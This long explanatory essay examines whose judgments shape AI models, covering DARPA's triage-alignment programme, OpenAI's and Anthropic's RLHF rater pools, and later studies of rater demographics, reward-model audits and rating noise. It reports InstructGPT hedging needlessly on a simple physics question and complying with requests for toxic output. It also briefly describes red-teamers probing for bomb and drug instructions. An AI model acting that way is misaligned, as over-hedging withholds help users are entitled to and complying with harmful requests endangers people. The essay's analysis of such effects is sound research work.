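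DARPA presents the programme as a study of whether software can be adjusted to a person and whether this makes the person more willing to delegate to it. It does not claim to have settled which person the software should follow. "We need to understand what to align to," the agency writes in its answers to applicants, adding that there is no fixed set of attributes. On this view, DARPA can test affiliation focus without recommending favouritism. Developers could use the same control to minimise affiliation focus, which is harder to do with a human medic.

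That is a fair description of an experiment, but DARPA still chooses whose views count when it defines success. It judges the software partly by whether medics would delegate to it, so a version that pleased medics and harmed enemy patients could still score well. The call for proposals also goes beyond making the software adjustable, because it describes the possibility of using a few experts as the standard for the whole force.

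DARPA recruited ethical and legal advisers and asked the programme's policy team to draft a model for certifying triage software. McVay and colleagues list supporting patient advocates as a possible future use, which would bring patients' priorities into medical decisions. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised software could amplify a medic's biases, for example by giving severely disabled patients lower priority, and they want military doctrine and ethical standards to limit the adjustments. Developers could follow that advice by letting medics adjust the "search or stay" setting while fixing "merit focus" and "affiliation focus" at their lowest levels. A medic who favours comrades would then get software that matches them less well and, if the programme's findings hold, would trust it less.

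## Paid raters: how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their first assistants

DARPA could choose its raters by occupation, but a company building a general-purpose chatbot can't, because users ask for anything from a bedtime story to help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hired freelancers through online job platforms, and in early 2022 each published a paper explaining how. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's early assistant. Both companies used RLHF, but they gave their raters very different amounts of freedom.

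### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of its outputs for each prompt. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so a small team could produce a lot of preference data. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so it could not detect or average out disagreements about those comparisons.

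OpenAI first screened applicants. They flagged sensitive content, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked outputs by quality. The researchers compared each applicant's answers on both tasks with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this last question because the law prevented it from hiring by demographic group. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, though the final choice was subjective.

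An applicant who often disagreed with OpenAI's staff about what was offensive was therefore unlikely to get the job. The people hired received training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They add that they don't claim researchers, contractors or customers are the right people for a model to learn from.

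Customers influenced the reward model by writing most of its prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. About 96% of the prompts were in English. Only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content, 8% asked for an opinion and 1% for a moral judgment. The raters' values could therefore show directly in only a small part of the data, although their taste in length, tone and wording could affect all of it.

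### Did it matter which contractors OpenAI hired?

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same two companies without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently didn't make the first group unusually like-minded, though the two groups may have judged different outputs.

The unscreened group supplied no training data, but preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the contractors who had trained it. In another test, OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the ratings from four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. The model was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose ratings it had been trained on.

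A loss of under three points suggests that replacing some of these contractors with others would have changed little. But all of them came through the same two companies and mostly judged everyday requests, so the test can't show what would have happened with raters from a different country or political background. Other researchers have since studied that question directly.

The instructions to raters affected InstructGPT more clearly than the choice of contractors did. OpenAI told raters to reward humility about uncertain answers, and the model became too cautious. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters rewarded hedging, as instructed, and that the reward model learned to do the same.

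OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, then reversed this order for the final evaluation. The finished model usually did what users asked even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The same 40 people would probably have produced a more cautious model if OpenAI had used the evaluation instructions from the start.

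### Anthropic's twenty busiest workers

Anthropic recruited from Upwork and from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. On MTurk it accepted only workers in the United States with Amazon's "Masters" qualification. It had tried workers from other countries but excluded them because their data looked considerably worse in spot checks, a difference it never studied systematically.

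Workers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Those testing helpfulness picked the better reply, while those doing red teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke harmful output, picked the worse one. Anthropic's researchers did not set out to define "helpful" or "harmless", writing that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter quality control.

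When the researchers looked for the most prolific MTurk workers, they found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. They read these people's conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and varied their topics, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. Together with the Upwork recruits, these "select" workers numbered about 30. The published totals add up to around 162,000 comparisons, so if 20 people supplied 80% of them, each made about 6,500 on average.

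The way Anthropic paid its raters helped determine whose judgments dominated. It paid Upwork freelancers by the hour and MTurk workers by the task, so MTurk workers had a reason to finish conversations quickly and take on more of them. The select group contained similar numbers of each, but its MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons.

Payment by the task also affected what people wrote. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that MTurk workers on Anthropic's red-teaming project earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Some of them saved time with a template, repeatedly asking the model for a term that began with a given letter and insulted some group.

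Anthropic's raters had less freedom than the remark about interpreting concepts "as they see fit" implies. Anthropic instructed them that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and gave them sample replies labelled "great" or "terrible". Researchers also discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack, where they talked every day. But Anthropic did not remove anyone for disagreeing with its staff, a difference from OpenAI's procedure.

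Anthropic's researchers and workers often disagreed. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, they made the same choice around 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it had learned from the workers' choices. One explanation is that many of the workers' disagreements with the researchers were mistakes, which partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of choices. That would mean the two groups' values were closer than the 63% figure suggests, but the evidence is weak because Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was a poor one.

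### Who answered the surveys

Both companies sent their raters anonymous demographic surveys. The table compares the results.

| | OpenAI contractors (19 replies) | Anthropic select workers (28 replies) | Anthropic general workers (115 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| University or college degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

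OpenAI's percentages for nationality correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Fewer than half of the contractors replied, few enough that one person changes each figure by more than five percentage points. Still, the survey suggests that InstructGPT did not learn from American preferences alone, since many of the people applying the American researchers' rules lived in Asia.

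Anthropic's raters were all either Americans recruited on MTurk or workers vetted on Upwork. They were much better educated than American adults overall, about a third of whom had a degree. Only one of the 28 select workers was Black and one was Hispanic. The 115 general workers also included only one Hispanic person, although Hispanic people make up almost a fifth of the American population.

People often cite the red-teaming paper for the demographics of Anthropic's raters. Its table gives the same counts as the general workers' column above. Those workers contributed less regularly and mostly did red teaming. The table leaves out the select workers, who probably made most of the judgments about helpfulness and so did most to shape the assistant.

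Even the right column can't show whose preferences the model learned, because it counts each person once, however many replies they judged. The surveys were anonymous, so Anthropic could not connect the answers to anyone's work. Ganguli and colleagues say this prevented them from studying whether people's backgrounds affected their attacks. In their data, about 50 of some 300 workers wrote around 80% of the attacks.

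A company can recruit a more varied pool within one country. *STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming study, reports that 24% of its participants were Black and 13% Hispanic. All the participants lived in the United States, which the researchers attribute to logistics.

### Whose judgment was it?

OpenAI's procedure mostly fits extension, one of Coyne's three roles for raters. The agreement tests, detailed instructions and chat room were all meant to get the contractors to judge as the researchers would, so it isn't a flaw that they didn't represent the public.

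Coyne notices that one of OpenAI's questions to applicants doesn't fit with its agreement tests. OpenAI asked which groups' sensitivities they understood, as though it wanted evidence about things its own staff might miss. Designers can want their model to respect standards they know little about, but an applicant who recognised an insult that the researchers had overlooked would have lost marks on the tests for flagging it.

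Anthropic's procedure came closer to producing evidence, because choosing raters by the quality of their conversations rather than their agreement with staff preserved their independence. Coyne objects that the discussions on Slack then reduced that independence. A larger difficulty is that twenty busy MTurk workers are a poor sample of what Americans consider harmful, and they were also unreliable on facts. They often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though the instructions warned them that the model invented links.

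Neither company gave its raters authority to decide on behalf of the public.

Coyne warns that companies may steer their raters while calling them independent, which he terms "responsibility laundering", but he does not show that either company did this. The warning fits OpenAI's paper badly, because the researchers say outright that the preferences are theirs. Anthropic's remark about letting workers interpret the concepts comes closer to what he describes, since the company chose the country, wrote the instructions and discussed the hard cases. But Anthropic discloses all of this in the same paper. The danger is greater when a company says only that it used "human feedback" and doesn't publish the instructions.

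### Did "delve" come from Africa?

If raters' backgrounds affect a model, they might leave traces in its vocabulary. The best-known candidate is "delve", which ChatGPT used noticeably often. Willison (2024) noted in April that the word was appearing in articles on the medical research site PubMed 10 to 100 times more often than a few years earlier. When the investor Paul Graham suggested that the word was a sign of bad writing, many Nigerians objected that it was normal in their formal English.

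The journalist Alex Hern proposed that these facts were connected. In a passage quoted in Elezea's *How cheap outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024), he argued that AI companies send rating work to low-wage English-speaking countries, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. On his account, the raters passed their vocabulary on to the chatbots.

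They could have done so by using the word in the example answers they wrote, but InstructGPT's figures make this unlikely to be the main cause. Its contractors wrote about 14,000 example answers, averaging a few dozen words each, for a total of less than half a million words. In a collection of Nigerian texts discussed below, "delve" appears about once every 80,000 words. If every contractor had used the word that often, it would have appeared in the examples about six times, compared with once or twice at the American rate. ChatGPT had different training data, which OpenAI has not published, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

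Raters could also have made the word more common by preferring answers that contained it. This is more plausible, because RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that Meta's Llama model used more often after training on human feedback, then imitated the rating procedure with human participants. The participants tended to prefer versions of a text that included certain overused words.

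This is good evidence that ratings can cause overuse, but it doesn't show that the taste is African, since people in many countries may find formal words more impressive. To support Hern's explanation, an experiment would have to show that Nigerian raters favour "delve" more than raters elsewhere do when judging the same texts.

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, used a platform closure to look for Nigerian raters' influence on Meta's Llama models. Scale AI closed its rating platform, Remotasks, to Nigerians between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Meta used Scale AI's raters for both models, Nigerians could have influenced Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1.

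Chooi had both models answer the same prompts, before and after the stage of training that includes human feedback. He counted every pair of adjacent words in the answers and compared the counts with those in Nigerian and American texts. His measure was the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which DARPA's researchers used to compare medics with software. For each model he calculated

Δ = distance from American English − distance from Nigerian English

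A rise in Δ means the model has moved towards Nigerian English relative to American English. The two models started at similar values. The later stage of training raised Δ for Llama 2 and lowered it for Llama 3.1, as the theory predicts. Llama 2 also came to avoid contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to.

The results for "delve" itself are much weaker, as the counts show.

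| Text | Uses of "delve" | Total word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 |
| American English | 22 | 7,004,385 |
| Llama 2 before human feedback | 1 | 256,597 |
| Llama 2 after | 7 | 223,695 |
| Llama 3.1 before human feedback | 2 | 243,634 |
| Llama 3.1 after | 12 | 243,718 |

The frequency of "delve" rose eightfold from its starting point in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1. But the eightfold figure depends on a single use, and Chooi concludes that the word is too rare in these texts to settle the question. The finished Llama 3.1 used "delve" more often than the finished Llama 2, although Remotasks had left Nigeria by then. That counts against Nigerian raters as the main explanation, unless Llama 3.1's use of the word came from training on text written by earlier chatbots.

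The broader shift in style has other possible causes. Meta changed more than its raters between the two models, including the example answers used in training. The Nigerian collection contains only written English, while the American one includes speech and fiction, where contractions are common. Chooi acknowledges that such differences in subject and setting could explain the result. He also had to infer that Meta used Scale AI's raters.

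Teachers and publishers use software that detects AI writing by comparing text with typical chatbot output. If chatbots have absorbed some Nigerian writing habits, the software may flag Nigerians' own writing as AI-generated, and people who have never rated anything may be accused of cheating. Chooi raises this possibility but does not test it.

### From crowdworkers to experts

The 2022 papers already show why developers would want more specialised raters. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, some workers asked the model how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, then had to judge how dangerous its answers were. The researchers didn't know whether any of the workers understood enough chemistry to do that. Anthropic's reward models also gave a much higher score to a detailed but inaccurate account of American presidential elections than to an honest admission of ignorance.

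The problem grew as models improved, because a rater who can't follow a proof can't tell which of two proofs is correct. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI now recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult questions and judge the answers. Some developers also have AI models do part of the rating.

Expertise helps raters judge facts but is much less relevant to judging tone or offence. Screening for degrees can also narrow the pool by income and age, since people with advanced qualifications tend to differ from the rest of the population in both. Even in 2022, OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters were unusually well educated.

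Rating work has become a large industry. According to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the European privacy group noyb, Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, who write prompts and rank answers. noyb lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government among Scale AI's customers. One of the sources it cites for the list is a news report about a leaked database.

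A platform's headcount is a poor guide to who does the work. Mindrift, a competitor owned by the data company Toloka, advertises for "AI tutors" and "AI trainers" in many countries. In South Africa, Arends and Cleary found hundreds and sometimes thousands of its adverts on LinkedIn. The Pulitzer Center, which supported their investigation, says Mindrift hires far more people than it has work for, to look large enough to win contracts from technology companies. The Center also describes low pay and no guaranteed work. If other platforms do the same, a small share of their registered workers may supply most of the ratings, as happened at Anthropic.

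Arends and Cleary cite a survey in which 42% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT, the highest rate in the world. Raters in Nairobi may therefore resemble a substantial group of users more closely than Anthropic's American raters did, so hiring in Africa does not necessarily widen the gap between raters and users.

The platforms hold a good deal of information about their workers. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the European Union's data-protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It alleges that Scale AI's platform Outlier tracks workers invasively and makes them verify their identity with biometric data before they can earn money. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale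 AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). No regulator had found that the company broke the law when Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reviewed the dispute a week later.

The complaints concern information about individual workers that Scale AI holds and chatbot users never see. A developer could tell users more without publishing names or face scans, by reporting how many people rated a model, which countries and professions they came from, and what share of the judgments each group supplied. Those shares would be more informative than anything in the 2022 surveys, and a platform that pays people for each task should already have the records to calculate them.

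## How much the identity of raters changes the result

OpenAI's test with unfamiliar contractors suggested that replacing raters with similar ones changes little. It is harder to establish whether a very different pool would produce a different chatbot, partly because people confuse three claims. The first is that groups of people rate the same answers differently, which a survey can show. The second is that existing reward models' scores match some groups' views more closely than others', which an audit can show. The third is that a model trained on one group's ratings behaves differently from the same model trained on another's, which only a training experiment can show.

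### Letting a small panel choose for everyone

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people around the world (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote an opening message, read replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on the participant's values and two on something controversial in the participant's community. Unlike OpenAI, they gave no instructions about what makes a good reply.

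The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Chance may account for part of these shifts, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The topic of conversation also affected the rankings. A model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, so groups that talk about different things can rank models differently without disagreeing about any particular reply.

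Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small panel choosing one chatbot for everybody. They repeatedly drew a panel from about 300 Americans matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, let it pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much the whole sample liked that model. Panels of 10 tended to make worse choices for the population than panels of 100. A company with very few raters therefore risks choosing badly for the population, even if it draws them from a representative sample. Panels of 100 men also did worse than panels of 100 people of all genders.

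Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White people picked models that Americans as a whole liked better but non-White participants liked less.

No panel could have satisfied most people. When the most popular model appeared beside three others chosen at random, Americans picked it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But they were choosing between finished models, so this is only weak evidence of what would happen if developers trained a new model on a panel's ratings.

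### Disagreement within groups

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, which makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided this problem by having all their American raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They sought similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters in each of three age groups. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, each conversation had ratings from 104 people, compared with three to five in most datasets. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and anyone who answered "yes" to at least one was counted as judging it unsafe. A second part of the dataset covers 990 conversations, with raters in the United States and India.

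*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from this data in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

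Even here, race leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The percentages come from 16 Black raters and nine White raters. Two Black raters picked at random disagree about whether the conversation is unsafe 44% of the time, compared with 48% for two White raters and 55% for a Black and a White rater. Race accounts for about 11% of the variation in these 48 verdicts, although Homan and colleagues chose the example because the groups differed so much.

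Across all 1,340 conversations, combinations of rater characteristics had strong effects on ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Ratings also depended on how harmful a conversation was, and Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to this. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the finding about them needs to be replicated.

Other datasets also show real group differences alongside much larger variation from other sources. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether raters labeled them sexist. Raters' demographics and random error together accounted for the other 8%. Yet the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater.

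These figures are compatible because most tweets are fairly clear cases. If a White rater has a 1% chance of calling a harmless tweet sexist, multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises the chance to only about 5%. For a borderline tweet with a 50% chance, the same multiplication raises it to 85%. A change of raters would therefore leave most labels unchanged but reverse many of those on borderline tweets.

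Raters' political affiliation can be only weakly related to their labels, even when the material is political. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for harmful posts about American elections. The association between raters' affiliation and how often they labelled a post as conspiracy was only 0.07, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

### Whose opinions do reward models score highly?

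Chatbots may refuse to answer a question or change their answer when the wording changes. Audits of reward models avoid this difficulty because a reward model gives every possible answer a score. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used these scores to compare seven publicly available reward models with 60 groups of Americans. The method extends one that Santurkar and colleagues devised for language models in their 2023 OpinionQA study.

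The questions came from Pew Research surveys on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. There were 493 of them, with answers in a natural order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all". Yang paired each question with each answer in turn, collected the scores and converted them into percentages. With two possible answers, the conversion is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula. The next step was to compare these percentages with a group's actual survey answers:

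alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, is how many steps along the scale answers must move, on average, to turn one set of percentages into the other. Suppose a question has five answers, and half of a group's answers would have to move one step to match the reward model's. W is then 0.5, and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875, where 1 is a perfect match.

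The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, as did those whose political party was "Other". Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked badly. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. It was most consistent for income (0.91) and least consistent for citizenship (0.05).

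The match between reward models and people depended more on the reward model than on the group of people. When Yang repeated the comparison with PRISM, using a different distance measure, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models.

Converting scores to percentages may affect which groups rank well. A reward model that gives all answers similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which resemble the answers of a divided group more than those of a group that mostly agrees. A group could then rank well because its members disagree with one another. This might help explain why people with extreme views, who probably cluster at the ends of the scale, ranked badly.

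Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They checked whether nine reward models ranked pairs of replies in the same order as the PRISM participants who had scored them. For each participant characteristic, they calculated the gap in agreement between the groups the models matched best and worst.

| Characteristic | Gap across the nine reward models (percentage points) | Reward models with a statistically significant difference |
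|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |

The differences by ethnicity and location are the most convincing, because they are large enough to matter and appear in nearly every reward model. The gaps for religion look bigger, but the difference between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow when there are many groups and some are small. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model might agree less with one group because people in that group asked about subjects on which anyone's preferences are hard to predict.

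An audit's result can also depend more on the dataset than on the model. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared language models' labels with those of different groups of raters. Within a dataset, the models tended to agree with the same group, but that group differed between datasets.

### Training one model on different people's ratings

The most direct experiment is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. Participants rated each reply on a five-point scale for qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women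 did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The statistical method suggests that these percentages refer to odds, so the differences in average rating were probably smaller.

The researchers then used DPO to train two copies of the same starting model, each on the same number of ratings from a different group. They repeated this for seven models of different sizes and designs. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. In further experiments, they changed the rating scale or how they combined ratings. The table shows differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

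| Change in the training data | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters in place of conservative ones | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters in place of Black ones | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women in place of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale in place of a two-point one | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings in place of majority votes | Toxicity | −0.084 |

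The raters' identity changed the models by three to five points out of 100. For comparison, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. The effects were also narrow. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

The method used to combine ratings had more than twice the effect of the raters' gender. Part of that effect may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating leaves about three times as many data points as keeping only the majority's verdict on each reply. But averaging also leaves one data point per reply, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. An average partly reflects the views of a minority that found a reply very toxic, which a majority vote discards.

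The experiment has several limitations. Agreement within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so "women's ratings" and "conservatives' ratings" each combined conflicting opinions. Each person rated only five of 1,761 replies, and the groups being compared may have rated partly different ones. Repeating the training on seven models shows that the result doesn't depend on one model's design, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. A new sample of raters might give larger or smaller differences.

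The scores also come from a single judge, GPT-4o mini. A model trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness, but those participants might have liked its replies better. To find out how well each model serves each group, researchers would need to have new members of both groups rate the replies.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants to return in 2025, and 530 people from 52 countries did. Each compared several versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was Meta's standard release. The researchers trained another with DPO on all PRISM participants' ratings. They trained a third on the same ratings and added a small adjustment learned from each participant's own ratings.

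On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above the standard release and the model tailored to each participant 5.8 points above it, so tailoring added only about 1.5 points. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, there was no reliable difference between the tailored model and the one trained on everyone's ratings.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the pooled ratings, but this doesn't show that a diverse pool is better than a narrow one. To test that, the researchers would have needed a version trained on the same number of ratings from, say, Americans alone. The two trained versions also wrote longer replies, which participants preferred. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the pooled version lost much of its advantage, but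 the tailored one kept a significant lead over the standard release.

Training a model on a country's data doesn't reliably make its answers resemble those of people there. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored how closely models matched the survey answers of many demographic groups before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture. The German version matched better in 42.5% of comparisons and worse in 49.7%. Even for groups within Germany, it improved in only 18 of 48. The Mexican version did no better within Mexico.

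Other researchers looked for a subtler effect by training a very small model on neutral PRISM conversations from one country at a time. They found no reliable sign that the model picked up that country's opinions on unrelated subjects. The test was exploratory and used only about 600 preference pairs per country, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

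Before attributing a difference in ratings to people's backgrounds, researchers need to know whether the same person would give the same rating twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for participants who had rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The participant's values don't explain that 90-point range, though the low score may partly reflect better alternatives on the screen, since PRISM participants usually rated several replies side by side.

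The reversal of 18.6% of majority verdicts was found in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. In 36% of pairs of similar prompts, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, so such errors do not mostly cancel out in a large pool, as random errors would. Removing the least consistent people therefore made the remaining verdicts stricter. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be mechanical, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing any large set of raters would probably also reverse some close votes.

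Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency. A company therefore can't avoid inconsistent raters by hiring from a different group, and even a pool that mirrors the population will contain some. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

People's general views about chatbots seem steadier than their scores for particular replies. In 2023, PRISM participants each wrote a short description of how they wanted an AI to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their descriptions two years later, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences.

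Even careful, consistent ratings lose information when developers pool them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous ratings can't reveal the average reward across different types of people, however many ratings a developer collects.

Pooled ratings can hide which of two options has the higher average reward. Suppose 70% of raters have a reward gap of 1 in favour of A and choose it 73% of the time, while the other 30% have a gap of 3 in favour of B and choose A only 5% of the time. Together they choose A about 53% of the time, although the average gap favours B by 0.2. A population in which everyone slightly prefers A could produce the same pooled data, but its average gap would favour A. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct for this by knowing which pairs of ratings came from the same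 person, even without knowing anything else about that person.

### Values from before the ratings

Some of the raters' apparent influence may come from the text a model learned from earlier. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a language model, which already has its own tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then used psychological word categories to analyse which scored highest and lowest. The two families favoured systematically different values. This difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and quantity of preference data.

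This weakens the inference, often drawn from audits, that a reward model matches a group badly because the group was missing from the raters. The underlying language model may instead have favoured other views from the start. Yang's seven reward models could rank groups similarly because they had similar raters or because their underlying language models were trained on similar text.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with human raters on content moderation, using four datasets of offensive or violent posts. All four models diverged consistently from raters in sub-Saharan Africa. The models varied in size and came from two families, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so the researchers suspect the cause is text that such models share from earlier training. But all four had also later been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't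 rule out an effect of raters.

Preference data still matters when models share a starting point. Two of the reward models that Li and colleagues tested share a Mistral base but learned from different preference data. The gap between the best- and worst-matched locations was 8.1 percentage points in one and 5.1 in the other. The experiment by Ali and colleagues also supports this, since changing the raters had a similar effect on models with seven different starting points.

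### What demographic categories leave out

The largest recent studies still group people mainly by the characteristics that survey companies record. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, and divided the participants into 22 groups by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Such a design can't show whether people in different occupations, such as nurses and accountants, want different things from a chatbot.

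Raters' occupation can matter a lot. Google's own safety specialists also judged the 350 DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters in 34% of cases. In 30% of conversations the specialist said unsafe and the majority said safe, and the reverse was true in 4%. The specialists write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have spotted violations others missed, or applied a stricter standard than the public's. Either way, a company that replaced its specialists with a demographically balanced crowd would get a more permissive definition of safety.

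Individuals also differ in ways that demographic categories don't capture. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how particular people would rate a text. The models usually predicted better when they could learn from a person's earlier ratings than when they had only demographic details, although some earlier research had found the opposite. In the experiment with returning PRISM participants, Kirk and colleagues also put personal details into the model's instructions. On average, participants gave 52 out of 100 to versions that received only facts such as age, gender and employment, and 59 to versions that received a summary of their past conversations and preferences. Both scored poorly, in large part because their replies were shorter.

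Raters may never use the system they help to train. Of the PRISM participants who later returned, 19.4% had never used a chatbot when they gave their first ratings in 2023, but only 2.1% still hadn't by 2025. Newcomers can judge whether a reply is rude or clear, but they are less able to tell which chatbot behaviors become irritating or harmful after months of use. PRISM also left out people who don't speak English, including those who use chatbots in other languages.

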